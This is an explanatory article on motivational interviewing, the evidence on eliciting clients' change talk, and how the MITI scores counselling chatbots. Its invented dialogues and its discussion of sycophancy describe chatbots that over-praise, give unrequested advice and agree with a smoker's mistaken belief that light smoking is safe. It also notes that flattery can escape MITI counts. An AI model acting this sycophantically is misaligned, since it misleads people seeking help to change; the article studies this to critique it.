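# Sycophancy and over-affirmation in counselling chatbots: explaining and praising instead of eliciting the client's own reasons for change

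## What does it mean to elicit change talk?

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a style of counselling for people who have mixed feelings about a change, such as quitting smoking or drinking less. The counsellor asks and listens so that the client, rather than the counsellor, voices the reasons for changing. MI grew out of addiction treatment in the 1980s and has since spread to health care, probation and social work. Its founders, Miller and Rollnick (2013), define it for the layperson in *Conversations about Change* as "a collaborative conversation style for strengthening a person's own motivation and commitment to change".

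Computer programs now attempt the same work. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers Towards the Decision to Quit* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes a counsellor for smokers built on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. People also tell general-purpose chat models that they drink too much, though these models were not designed as counsellors. A common complaint about both kinds of program is that they explain, advise and praise where a trained counsellor would ask. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (Zeng and Nakano, 2025) cites earlier work in which counselling systems imposed solutions without asking for context and lectured users into change.

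### Ambivalence and the righting reflex

Ambivalence means wanting a change and not wanting it at the same time. According to Ali and colleagues, more than half of all smokers are ambivalent about quitting. Competing motives usually hold such people back, rather than ignorance. Miller and Rollnick point out that most smokers know that smoking is harmful, and most people with diabetes can recite what uncontrolled blood sugar will do to them.

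A helper who sees someone making a mistake wants to step in and correct them. Miller and Rollnick call this urge the "righting reflex"; the Australian Psychological Society's *How to use motivational interviewing* uses the term "fixing reflex". An ambivalent person already has arguments both for and against change, so when the helper argues for it, the client answers "Yes, but..." and argues against it. Counsellors used to interpret that answer as denial or resistance. Miller and Rollnick think anyone would react this way to hearing someone else present half of their own case.

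A client who spends the hour defending cigarettes in such a debate may leave more attached to them, because people tend to trust their own opinions over other people's and learn what they think partly by hearing themselves say it. How strong the evidence is that defending cigarettes causes this attachment is a question for the research on client speech.

Miller and Rollnick demonstrate this to trainees with an exercise. Each trainee picks a change they have been putting off, and a partner tells them how much they need it, lists the reasons, explains how to do it, assures them they can and urges them to get on with it. Perhaps one person in 20 finds this helpful. Most feel some mixture of anger, defensiveness, discomfort and powerlessness, and a few decide they don't want the change after all. Then the partner gives no advice and asks why they would want to make the change, how they might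 go about it, what the three best reasons are and how important it is. The partner sums up the answers and asks, "So what do you think you'll do?" Now people mostly report feeling understood and hopeful. This is limited evidence, because it comes from trainers' experience in workshops, with no control group. It is still relevant to chatbots because the unhelpful partner reassures as well as argues, and most people react badly anyway.

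Instruction can still be appropriate. Miller and Rollnick describe a range of helping styles, from directing through guiding to following. A doctor explaining how to take a medicine is directing, while a companion to a dying patient may do best to follow. MI uses the guiding style, in which the counsellor listens closely and offers expertise when the client needs it.

### Change talk and sustain talk

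Change talk is anything the client says in favour of making a particular change, and sustain talk is anything they say in favour of leaving things as they are. Early writing on MI classed sustain talk as "resistance", but *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* describes it as the other side of the client's ambivalence, which the counsellor should meet with empathy.

Counsellors sort change talk into seven kinds. The examples of change talk below come from *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a guide from SAMHSA, the US government's agency for substance abuse and mental health. The examples of sustain talk come from *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, by Houck, Moyers and colleagues, a manual for coders, who label recorded sessions line by line.

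| Kind | Change talk, from SAMHSA | Sustain talk, from Houck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | "I hope to start going to AA." | "I want to keep getting high." |
| Ability | "I could start going to AA." | "I just don't think it's realistic right now." |
| Reason | "Going to AA would help me feel more supported." | "Being high makes the day go easier." |
| Need | "I have to stop drinking." | "I don't need to stop." |
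| Commitment | "I swear I will go to an AA meeting this year." | "I'll probably buy some more weed after I get paid." |
| Activation | "I'm ready to go to my first AA meeting." | (no separate code) |
| Taking steps | "I went to an AA meeting." | "I decided to try every type of beer at the bar." |

The kinds of change talk can be hard to tell apart. SAMHSA classes "I could start going to AA" as ability, while Houck and colleagues class "I could start calling a cab instead of driving home after drinking" as commitment, because the speaker is choosing an option they are clearly capable of. SAMHSA tells counsellors not to worry about such distinctions during a session, but they do have to hear whether the client is speaking for or against change.

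Whether a statement counts as change talk depends on the goal. If the goal is to stop smoking, "I need to quit smoking" is change talk. If the goal is only to reach a decision about smoking, that sentence is not change talk, but "I hate being so wishy-washy" is. This example comes from the *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2014), which sets out the MITI, the standard instrument for scoring how well a session follows MI. A plain report of behaviour points neither toward nor away from change. A client who says they drank on Monday, Wednesday and Friday is stating a fact, but adding "instead of every day" makes it a step taken toward change.

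### The counsellor's moves

Eliciting, which MI writers also call evoking, relies mainly on questions and reflections. An open question, such as "How might you be able to do that?", invites the client to think before answering. Houck and colleagues count the same question as closed if it begins with "Do you have any idea", because the client could then answer yes or no.

A reflection is a statement that restates what the client means. Moyers and colleagues imagine a client who is angry that someone else on the family's insurance has got a third speeding ticket in three months. "You're furious about this" is a simple reflection, which adds almost nothing. "This is the last straw for you" is a complex reflection because it adds a meaning the client only implied. The counsellor is guessing at that meaning and learns from the client's reply whether the guess was right.

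Counsellors also steer the conversation through what they choose to reflect. If a drinker badly wants to quit but doubts they can, a counsellor may reflect the desire or the doubt, and in MI the desire usually gets more attention. When a reflection includes both, SAMHSA advises joining them with "and" and putting the change talk second. So eliciting change talk is far from neutral listening. Miller and Rollnick themselves remark that any successful salesperson knows the value of having the other person voice the reasons.

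An affirmation names a specific strength or effort the client has shown, as in SAMHSA's example, "You got discouraged last week but kept going to your AA meetings."

A few words can turn information into advice, as a set of examples from Moyers and colleagues shows. A counsellor who says they think cardiac rehabilitation is "the best choice for most people in your situation" is giving information. A counsellor who says they think it is "the best choice for you" is advising without permission, which MITI coders record as "Persuade", along with other attempts to change the client's mind by argument or facts. If the counsellor adds "What do you think about this as an option?", it becomes advice with permission.

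A counsellor can get permission to give advice by asking for it, or by wording the advice so that the client is free to ignore it. A client also gives permission by asking what to do, so by this standard a chatbot that answers "what should I do?" with advice has committed no fault. Moyers and colleagues let permission cover several minutes of talk, but a counsellor who changes the subject or starts prescribing a plan may need to ask again.

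Clients seem to draw a similar line, objecting to being pushed but not to being informed. Borsari, Delacruz and colleagues (2026), in *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing*, interviewed three smokers while designing a chatbot. The smokers wanted it to be inquisitive and encouraging, without lectures or advice-giving. They also wanted facts about the benefits of quitting and a menu of methods to choose from. Three people are too few to settle the question, but their wishes were consistent.

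### Affirmation and praise

Praise is a favourable judgement. "I am proud of you" tells the client what the counsellor thinks of them, and SAMHSA suggests replacing it with a sentence that starts with "you" and describes the client's hard work. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *Motivational Interviewing* also distinguishes affirmation from cheerleading, such as "You can do it!", and describes two kinds of affirmation. A simple affirmation notes a good action, while a complex one notes the value or quality behind it.

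The objection to praising and agreeing with clients goes back to the psychologist Thomas Gordon, whose twelve "roadblocks" to communication are still taught to people who treat tobacco dependence. The list used by UMass Chan Medical School (2025) includes both, along with lecturing and criticising. According to SAMHSA, these responses all move the focus of the conversation from the client to the counsellor.

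Experts disagree about what counts as an affirmation. Houck and colleagues count "Way to go". Moyers and colleagues exclude both that and "You did great!" because neither is tied to anything the client did, and they acknowledge that their definition is stricter than Miller and Rollnick's. They do accept "Yahoo! You made it to your goal!" A study that reports how often a chatbot "affirms" therefore needs to state its definition, since the same reply can count as good practice under one manual but not another.

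### One smoker, two conversations

A smoker says, "I know I should quit, my daughter hates it, but it's the only break I get." I invented this example and the smoker's later answers to illustrate the labels, so they aren't evidence of how real clients respond.

The line opens with change talk, closest to the "need" category, and closes with sustain talk, a reason to go on smoking. The middle, about the daughter's dislike of smoking, is harder to classify. Houck and colleagues treat "My parents don't like me smoking" as neutral unless the client shows a wish to please them. By the same rule, the daughter's dislike does not yet count as the smoker's own reason to quit.

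Suppose first that a chatbot informs and praises. "You should be so proud of yourself for being honest about this!" is praise. "Part of what feels like a break is just nicotine easing your withdrawal" is information, but it works as a rebuttal because it comes right after the smoker's complaint. "Try a five-minute walk instead" is advice given without permission. The smoker responds with more sustain talk, and a better argument than the first one: "Yes, but I get ten minutes, and out there is the only place nobody wants anything from me."

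The chatbot next offers sympathy followed by praise: "That sounds exhausting, and you're doing amazingly." It then gives more advice without permission ("Keep some nicotine gum in your pocket") and some cheerleading ("You've got this!"). The smoker responds with a neutral report, "I tried gum," and then with sustain talk, "It's just not the right time." The chatbot's last reply begins with agreement ("You're right, now isn't the time") and ends with more advice without permission ("When you're ready, set a date and throw out your ashtrays"). Nothing the chatbot has said is unkind, and most of it is sensible, but the smoker has found two more reasons to carry on and none to stop, and the daughter is no longer mentioned.

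Now suppose the chatbot tries to elicit change talk. It says, "Those ten minutes are the only ones that belong to you, and it bothers you that your daughter hates it." This is a complex reflection that puts the side favouring change second, and "it bothers you" is a guess the smoker can reject. The chatbot then asks an open question: "What is it about her hating it that gets to you?" The smoker says, "She hides my lighters. She's seven, and I don't want her lying awake thinking I'll get ill." This is change talk, because the smoker has given their own reason for change.

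"You don't want her to worry" is a simple reflection, and "How could you keep the break without the cigarette?" is another open question. The smoker says, "I could go out there and leave the packet in the car. I did that on Monday, actually." The first sentence counts as ability or commitment, depending on the manual, and the second counts as taking steps. The chatbot replies with an affirmation, "You found a way to keep your ten minutes, and you've already done it once." It then offers advice with permission, "Some people find gum helps with the craving, though it may not suit you. Would you like to hear how they use it?"

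The gum comes up in both conversations. In the second, it is suggested after the smoker has begun to plan, and in a way that makes it easy to refuse.

### Sycophancy and two neighbouring faults

In writing about AI, sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. The first conversation has three faults, each of which can occur without the others, and calling them all sycophancy would hide the differences between them.

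A model can explain too much by giving facts to a person who already knows them, or advice they did not ask for. It can do this without flattery. A stern lecture on lung disease also explains too much, and according to Miller and Rollnick it tends to annoy the listener, whereas a sycophant wants to please.

Over-affirmation means affirming, praising or reassuring so often or so indiscriminately that it crowds out inquiry or endorses what the counsellor should examine. A model can do this without giving any advice, and even accurate affirmations can take the place of questions. Moyers and colleagues describe affirmations as relatively "inexpensive" for the interviewer, and their coders typically stop crediting them after two or three repetitions in a conversation.

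A chatbot can agree briefly and neutrally with a claim it should question, and this is the clearest case of sycophancy. If a smoker reasons that five cigarettes a day carry no risk, "That makes sense" contains no praise or lecture, but it may do more harm than either. Counsellors have long faced the same hazard, and Houck and colleagues address it by separating acceptance from agreement, so that a counsellor may respect an opinion without sharing it and accept a choice without approving of it.

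A reflection can look like giving in to a reader who doesn't know motivational interviewing (MI). When a client has no plans to quit drinking, SAMHSA recommends answering, "You don't think that abstinence would work for you right now." This reflects the client's view and leaves the subject open. MI also allows counsellors to address a client's mistakes. Flatly contradicting the client counts against the counsellor, but Moyers and colleagues give full credit to one who asks permission to share a concern about a client's plan to drink moderately.

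## Does it matter who voices the reasons for change?

Miller and Rollnick would expect a real smoker to respond to lectures and to questions much as the invented one did. They would also expect a client who argues for quitting to become more likely to quit. Researchers call this the technical hypothesis, which holds that skilful use of MI draws out change talk and that change talk leads to change. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* pairs it with a relational component, which is the counsellor's empathy and the spirit in which they treat the client.

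The objection to chatbots that explain and praise depends on both halves of the technical hypothesis: that questions draw out more change talk than lectures do, and that change talk affects what clients do next. If either half is false, a chatbot that lectures is no worse a counsellor for lecturing.

Researchers test the hypothesis by recording sessions, labelling each remark, and asking clients months later how much they drink or smoke. Most of these sessions concern alcohol or drugs, and the counsellors are human.

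### What counsellors do and what clients say

*The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014) pooled 12 such studies, with 1,004 clients. An update, *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018), pooled 36 studies, with 3,025 clients. The original researchers supplied their correlations directly for 34 of the 36 studies, which reduces the risk that the analysis includes only favourable results.

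Both analyses group counsellors' remarks by whether MI recommends them. Open questions, reflections and affirmations count as "MI-consistent", and confrontations, warnings and unsolicited advice as "MI-inconsistent". The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1. In the last three rows a positive figure means clients did better at follow-up, and "n.s." marks a figure that chance could easily produce.

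| Relation | Magill and colleagues, 2014 | Magill and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent remarks and change talk | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| MI-consistent remarks and sustain talk | 0.10 (n.s.) | 0.40 |
| MI-inconsistent remarks and change talk | −0.17 | 0.06 (n.s.) |
| MI-inconsistent remarks and sustain talk | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Amount of change talk and outcome | 0.06 (n.s.) | about 0 (n.s.) |
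| Amount of sustain talk and outcome | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| Balance of change talk over sustain talk and outcome | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Much of the 0.55 in the top row probably comes from differences in session length, so it is likely weaker support than it looks. A long session contains more of everything, so counts of any two kinds of talk tend to rise together. This may also be part of the reason that MI-consistent remarks go with more sustain talk, which the theory does not predict.

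One way round the problem is to use proportions. Clients' talk does lean further toward change when a larger share of the counsellor's remarks are MI-consistent, but the correlation in the 2018 analysis is only 0.11. Another way is to note what the client says straight after each remark. In the 2014 analysis, the correlation between MI-consistent remarks and change talk was 0.09 in studies that did this, against 0.52 in studies that used session totals. A correlation of 0.1 means that counsellors' remarks account for about 1% of the variation in what clients say.

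The difference between a good counsellor and a bad one could still be much larger than that. Almost all these counsellors had training and supervision for a clinical trial, so they differed little from one another and rarely did anything inconsistent with MI. Magill and colleagues cite an early controlled comparison of two styles with problem drinkers, which found more resistance among clients whose therapists confronted them. *Dairy veterinarians' skills in motivational interviewing are linked to client verbal behavior* also found an association between MI skill and change talk when vets advised farmers, although its results on sustain talk were inconclusive.

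A newer study, *Evaluating motivational interview quality using large language models and hidden Markov models* (Lim, Jung and Kim, 2025), found sharper contrasts. It used a language model to score clients' remarks in 30 good and 10 bad interviews, and clients in the bad interviews tended to get stuck in talk against change. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the interviews came from videos with titles such as "How NOT to do Motivational Interviewing", and clients in such videos can be expected to behave as the theory predicts.

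### Affirmation and information

The pooled figures can't be used to judge the complaint that chatbots explain and praise too much, because coders put the two behaviours in different groups. They count affirmation as consistent with motivational interviewing (MI), but put giving information in a residual group with closed questions, which is neither consistent nor inconsistent. Researchers have to look at explaining and praising separately.

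In *Which Individual Therapist Behaviors Elicit Client Change Talk and Sustain Talk* (2016), Apodaca, Jackson and colleagues studied sessions that eight therapists held with 92 college students. The students' university had sent each of them to a single session about their drinking. For each type of therapist remark, the researchers compared how often change talk came next with how often it would come next by chance.

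Open questions and reflections led to more change talk and more sustain talk. Simple reflections did this just as well as complex ones, which are harder to learn. Giving information and asking closed questions led students to say less for or against changing their drinking and more that was unrelated to change.

Affirmation was the only move that both raised change talk and lowered sustain talk. Students responded to an affirmation with change talk 40% of the time, sustain talk 5% of the time and something neutral otherwise. The odds of change talk were about one and a half times as high after an affirmation as after other remarks, and the odds of sustain talk were less than half as high.

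On this evidence, affirming clients is good practice, and a chatbot isn't wrong merely to do it. The coders counted anything "positive or complimentary" as affirmation, including expressions of appreciation and confidence, so they included much of what stricter coders would call praise. The complaint therefore has to be that chatbots affirm too much or at the wrong time. These therapists affirmed clients about six times in a session, or roughly once in every 28 remarks. A chatbot that compliments the user in every reply is far outside that range, and the study provides no evidence about the effects of affirming that often.

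The finding is also fragile because it rests on 57 occasions when change talk followed an affirmation and only 8 when sustain talk did. Therapists may tend to affirm people who have just said something hopeful, in which case the next hopeful remark might have come without the affirmation. Apodaca and colleagues suggest that an affirmation often works as a reflection of the client's own change talk.

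*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, a study of 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia, produced a less encouraging result. Patients responded neutrally to nine out of ten affirmations and remarks stressing that the choice was theirs, about the same as for the therapists' miscellaneous remarks. Affirmation did no evident harm, but it didn't elicit much either.

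The direction of a question did matter in those sessions. When therapists asked about not taking the medicine, patients replied with sustain talk 58% of the time and change talk 8% of the time. Questions about both sides drew change talk 36% of the time and sustain talk 19%. Reflections work similarly, according to a study that Apodaca and colleagues cite. Reflecting either change talk or sustain talk brings more of the same kind. So if a chatbot asks a smoker "What do you enjoy about smoking?", the question will probably draw a defence of smoking, even though it is open.

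The turn-by-turn result overstates the case against giving information. In the student sessions, information made up about a fifth of what the therapists said, six times as much as affirmation. Part of each session was a report on the student's own drinking, and the coding manual's example of information is telling a man that his 18 drinks a week put him in the 96th percentile for his age. He may not mention change in his reply but still think about the figure later, and the analysis would miss this because it looked only at the very next remark.

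Trials of such reports suggest that information can help when it comes with MI. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* (Gaume, McCambridge and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial that gave 279 heavy-drinking students a personal report, an MI session, both, or only an assessment. Six months later, the students who got both were drinking less than any of the other groups, and neither the report nor the session worked on its own. The combination also did better in a trial with 727 students, but two smaller trials found no difference.

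Unsolicited advice remains almost untested. The eight therapists gave it 48 times in 92 sessions, too seldom for analysis. Gaume and colleagues call the lack of research on direct advice striking, and not all the evidence they found favours MI. An early review of brief alcohol interventions described advice as their essence, since every programme it covered told people explicitly to cut down or stop. In a study of 62 young Swiss men, those whose counsellors gave more advice later drank less.

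### Does change talk predict change?

The idea that clients' words predict their behaviour owes much to the psychologist Paul Amrhein. He and his colleagues (2003) scored how strongly each statement in MI sessions with 84 drug users committed the speaker to a course of action. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* (Llanes, Amastae and colleagues, 2025) describes the scale, which runs from −5 to +5. "I will probably quit" scores +2, and "There is no doubt about it; I will quit" scores +5. Strong commitment late in the session predicted which clients would be doing well a year later. Amrhein concluded that desires and reasons matter mainly because they build up to commitment.

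Later studies only partly support this. In both pooled analyses, the amount of change talk did not predict outcomes. Sustain talk predicted worse outcomes, with correlations of 0.24 in 2014 and 0.19 in 2018, and the balance between the two also predicted outcomes, at 0.12 and 0.16. Sustain talk is the best single predictor by a small amount, but its margin of error overlaps with that of the balance, and neither accounts for more than about 6% of the variation in outcomes. *Understanding the process of motivational interviewing* (Romano and Peters, 2016), a review of 37 studies, supports the theory more strongly, finding that change-oriented language is consistently associated with good outcomes. However, it relied on what researchers had chosen to publish, so the 2018 figures deserve more weight.

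Research with emergency department patients who drank too much linked MI-consistent remarks to change talk, but did not reliably link change talk to reduced drinking. Jacques Gaume and colleagues coded 97 sessions of about 15 minutes each and found that MI-consistent remarks were the only kind that patients followed with change talk more often than expected by chance. Over whole sessions, such remarks correlated at 0.52 with change talk and 0.28 with sustain talk. In the same patients, Magill and colleagues found correlations with reduced drinking of only 0.07 for change talk and 0.01 for the balance of change talk over sustain talk. Neither differs reliably from zero.

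One kind of change talk did predict these patients' drinking a year later: statements that they were able to change. In a study of 54 homeless adolescents, reasons for change predicted less substance use a month later, while statements of commitment did not. Among young Swiss men, the predictor was a mixture of ability, desire and need. Magill, Bernstein and colleagues (2019), in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, pooled the studies that separate these kinds of statement and concluded that they are not equally informative. Still, when researchers test half a dozen kinds of statement and a different one succeeds each time, some of the successes are likely to be luck, though different people may also need to say different things.

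In the emergency-department sessions, patients of the better MI counsellors cut down whether or not they had sounded able to change, while the weaker counsellors succeeded mostly with patients who already sounded able. Gaume and colleagues add that avoiding MI-inconsistent remarks mattered more than making many MI-consistent ones. A chatbot with poor technique might therefore do well enough with users who are ready to act but fail those who are still torn.

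### Talking and typing

People type to most chatbots, and typing may change what they say. Llanes and colleagues tested this with 150 university students who had mixed feelings about cannabis, about a third of whom had never used it. They randomly assigned each student to a face-to-face interview or an interview by instant messaging. In the messaging interviews, a human interviewer typed from the next room, following the same script.

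The typed interviews took three times as long (38 minutes against 13) and produced half as many words. The students who typed gave far fewer reasons for using less cannabis, typically 8 rather than 19, but change talk made up about the same share of what each group said. The difference in sustain talk was borderline significant.

Two months later, 112 of the students reported their cannabis use, which did not differ between the groups. Students who spoke more strongly in favour of change face to face tended to use somewhat less later, while those who did so in typed interviews tended to use slightly more. The difference between these relations was significant, but neither was reliable by itself.

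This is good news for text as a medium, since people will type change talk if someone asks the right questions. But the trial is a poor test of MI, because the interviewers deliberately stayed neutral and asked equally about the benefits and drawbacks of cannabis instead of trying to draw out change talk. Every group was also interviewed, so the trial can't show whether either format changed anyone's behaviour.

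### Does the talk cause the change?

A drinker who has already decided to stop will probably say so in the session and then stop, whoever asks the questions. In that case, change talk would reflect motivation rather than cause change. Most of the correlations in the 2018 analysis are not adjusted for how much clients drank beforehand or how ready they were to change. When Llanes and colleagues adjusted for students' earlier cannabis use, the relation between change talk and later use disappeared.

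There is some evidence on the other side. In another analysis of the emergency-department sessions, patients who leaned toward change by the end drank less later, regardless of how they had talked at the start. Something could have changed during the conversation, or the patients could have made up their minds beforehand and said so only near the end.

The most direct test would have some clients argue for their habit and see whether they become more attached to it, as Miller and Rollnick suspect. An exercise called the decisional balance comes close by having clients list both the advantages and the disadvantages of changing. In one trial that Gaume and colleagues review, students who had an ordinary MI session were drinking less than an untreated group after a month, but students whose session included the exercise were not. A pooled analysis of college programmes found smaller reductions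 in drinking where counsellors used it. But an earlier analysis by the same team had found a slight benefit for alcohol problems, and in another trial the exercise on its own made no difference. Inviting people to defend a habit may well do harm, but these studies don't establish that it does.

Researchers have also tested whether MI skills reduce drinking through change talk. In a small study of heavy-drinking students, MI-consistent remarks were associated with change talk, and change talk with less drinking, but the indirect effect of the remarks on drinking was not significant. This is unsurprising given the pooled correlations of 0.11 and 0.16. Even if both were entirely causal and change talk accounted for the whole effect, a counsellor's share of MI-consistent remarks would correlate with the client's outcome at about 0.02, which only a very large study could detect.

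Simply adding more questions and reflections doesn't seem to solve the problem. Gaume and colleagues describe a study of 18 counsellors, from beginners to experts, working with young men who drank heavily. Men whose counsellors scored well for empathy and general MI spirit, avoided MI-inconsistent remarks and used a high share of complex reflections did better than men who had no session. So did men whose counsellors made fewer MI-consistent remarks, but not those whose counsellors made the most. In a separate study of 327 students with peer counsellors, more open questions and more simple reflections were associated with heavier drinking months later. Perhaps unskilled counsellors fall back on these techniques when a conversation is going badly. Either way, a high count of them is poor evidence of good counselling, whether by a person or a chatbot.

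### How much does MI achieve?

The benefit of change talk can't be larger than the benefit of MI as a whole. *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 93 studies of MI for alcohol and drug use, with 22,776 participants. Straight after treatment, people who had received MI were doing better than people who had received nothing by 0.48 of a standard deviation, which means the average person in the MI group did better than roughly two thirds of the other group. This estimate comes from six studies with 471 people, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.89. The reviewers judged 69 of the 93 studies to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect. *Review Update*, Cochrane's summary of the same review, describes the benefit over no treatment as short-lived and Cochrane's confidence in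 the evidence as moderate at best.

The advantage shrinks further against other treatments. Llanes and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 119 studies that put it at 0.22 of a standard deviation. Magill and colleagues, summarising four earlier meta-analyses, describe MI as about equal to other viable treatments. People evidently also change with counsellors who work in other ways, so a chatbot that elicited users' own reasons for change as well as a trained counsellor might reduce their drinking or smoking modestly, and possibly no more than a competent program of a different kind would.

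## How are explaining, praising and eliciting measured?

Testing the claim that a chatbot explains too much and asks too little requires counting how often it does each. Researchers often skip this step. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 15 studies of language models used for motivational interviewing (MI), only six of which checked whether the model was practising MI.

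The standard measure is the MITI, which Moyers and colleagues designed for recordings of human counsellors. A coder takes a random 20-minute segment of a session, knowing in advance which change the counsellor is working towards. The coder counts certain kinds of remark and then rates the whole segment on four scales.

### Ten kinds of remark

The coder divides each of the counsellor's turns into separate thoughts and gives each thought at most one code. Of the ten codes, three count as adherent to MI, two as non-adherent, and five as neither.

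| Code | What it covers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Giving Information | Neutral facts, feedback or professional opinion | Neither |
| Persuade | Arguing for change, or advising without permission | Non-adherent |
| Persuade with Permission | The same, when the client has agreed to it or is free to ignore it | Neither |
| Question | Any question, open or closed | Neither |
| Simple Reflection | Restating what the client said | Neither |
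| Complex Reflection | Adding a meaning the client only implied | Neither |
| Affirm | Naming a specific strength, effort or intention | Adherent |
| Seeking Collaboration | Sharing power, for instance by asking permission to give advice | Adherent |
| Emphasising Autonomy | Stressing that the decision belongs to the client | Adherent |
| Confront | Contradicting, warning, blaming or shaming | Non-adherent |

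Each MITI code counts only once per turn, so a counsellor who gives five pieces of unrequested advice in one turn gets a single Persuade, the same as a counsellor who gives one. This matters little when turns are short, but chatbots tend to write paragraphs. In the real sessions that Jha and colleagues studied, the psychiatrist's typical turn was 7 words long, while three language models replying to the same clients typically used between 27 and 46. Jha and colleagues had to add their own penalty for length because the MITI has none.

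A coder who can't decide whether an explanation is Persuade or Giving Information must choose Giving Information, the more lenient code, because Moyers and colleagues wanted to set a high bar for Persuade. To recognise Confront, coders rely heavily on tone of voice, which typed conversations lack.

### Four ratings of the whole conversation

The coder also gives four global ratings from 1 to 5, starting from 3 and moving up or down.

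*Cultivating change talk* is the rating that comes closest to measuring eliciting. A counsellor who only educates, or who supplies the reasons for change instead of drawing them from the client, gets a 1. To get a 5, a counsellor must consistently try to deepen and strengthen whatever the client says in favour of change. A low score doesn't necessarily mean bad care, since a counsellor taking a medical history may be kind and competent without encouraging any change talk.

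*Softening sustain talk* measures how well the counsellor avoids dwelling on the client's reasons for not changing. A counsellor who uses open questions and reflections skilfully can still score low by using them to explore those reasons at length.

*Partnership* is low when the counsellor acts as the expert and high when the client's ideas shape the session. *Empathy* measures how well the counsellor grasps the client's point of view. Coders are supposed to keep it separate from warmth, sympathy and support, so a chatbot shouldn't score well just for sounding kind.

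The coder then combines the ratings and counts into summary scores.

| Score | Formula | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | (cultivating change talk + softening sustain talk) ÷ 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Relational | (partnership + empathy) ÷ 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Share of complex reflections | complex ÷ (simple + complex) | 40% | 50% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | all reflections ÷ questions | 1:1 | 2:1 |
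| Total adherent | Affirm + Seeking Collaboration + Emphasising Autonomy | none set | none set |
| Total non-adherent | Persuade + Confront | none set | none set |

The MITI's thresholds are based on expert opinion. Moyers and colleagues thought there was enough evidence to keep the two reflection thresholds from earlier versions, but they had no data to set thresholds for the adherent and non-adherent totals.

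Coders count at most one reflection and one question per turn. A chatbot that ends every reply with a question therefore cannot have a reflection-to-question ratio above 1:1, however good its reflections are, unless some of its questions count as Seeking Collaboration instead.

### Scoring a short conversation

In an invented conversation where the goal is to drink less, a woman says she would like to cut down, but wine is how she unwinds after work. The chatbot replies, "You want your evenings back" (Complex Reflection), and asks, "How much are you drinking at the moment?" (Question). She says it's a bottle most nights, and that last Sunday she couldn't remember putting her son to bed. The chatbot replies, "You're a caring mother, and it shows" (Affirm), "That scared you" (Complex Reflection), and "Guidelines advise women to have no more than seven drinks a week" (Giving Information).

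She says she knows that, and that she went ten days without a drink in January. The chatbot replies, "Ten days took real determination" (Affirm), and asks, "What made you start again?" (Question). She explains that all her friends drink and that evenings without wine are dull. The chatbot says, "You're a loyal friend" (Affirm) and "A night without wine feels like a night on your own" (Complex Reflection). She agrees, and wonders whether this is the right time to change. The chatbot finishes with "You're not sure this is the right time" (Simple Reflection), "Nobody else can make that choice for you" (Emphasising Autonomy) and "You're doing great!" (no code).

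Three of the chatbot's four reflections are complex (75%), and it offers four reflections to two questions, a ratio of 2:1. Both figures reach the "good" threshold. The chatbot also makes four adherent remarks and no non-adherent ones.

The chatbot does worse on the global ratings. The forgotten bedtime was the woman's strongest reason to change, and the chatbot answered it with a compliment and a guideline. It then asked why she had started drinking again and reflected her reasons for carrying on. A coder might give it 2 for cultivating change talk and 2 for softening sustain talk, giving a technical score of 2, below "fair". With 3 for partnership and 4 for empathy, its relational score would be 3.5, which just reaches "fair".

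If the chatbot had left out the compliment and the guideline and had asked, "What would you like those bedtimes to be like?", the reply would have been better MI, because the question invites her to voice a reason of her own. But its counts would have been worse. With three questions, the ratio would have fallen from 2:1 to 1.3:1, and the adherent total would have dropped from four to three.

### What the MITI misses

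The compliments in this example could only improve the chatbot's totals. A chatbot could compliment and inform the client in every reply without being penalised.

The benefit to the chatbot is limited, though. The adherent total has no threshold, so affirmations alone can't make a counsellor "good". An affirmation that is also a reflection counts only as an affirmation, which keeps it out of the reflection-to-question ratio. The limit on repeated affirmations also reduces the benefit, although a chatbot that praises something different each time may avoid it.

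The bigger problem is that MITI coders don't code generic praise, so a conversation with thirty instances of "You've got this!" can have the same counts as one with none. They don't code agreement either, whether the client is right or wrong. Researchers therefore can't detect sycophancy from MITI counts, and they have to count praise separately to measure how much a chatbot praises.

The global ratings penalise too much explaining more directly than too much praise. The description of the lowest score for cultivating change talk mentions education and reasons supplied by the counsellor, but none of the descriptions mentions too much praise. Praise lowers the softening score when the counsellor uses it to encourage the client's arguments against change (sustain talk). Otherwise, a coder can penalise it only indirectly, by noticing the questions it displaced. Some of the guidance may favour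 a flattering chatbot. A counsellor can earn a top partnership score partly by discussing strengths rather than deficits, and coders may give a high softening score when the client offers no sustain talk, whatever the reason.

Short conversations also lack this correction, because Moyers and colleagues advise coders to use only the counts when a session lasts two to five minutes. The MITI is also of little use when the counsellor has no particular change in mind. For example, if someone asks a chatbot whether to leave their job, there is no agreed change for it to elicit reasons for.

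### Two other instruments

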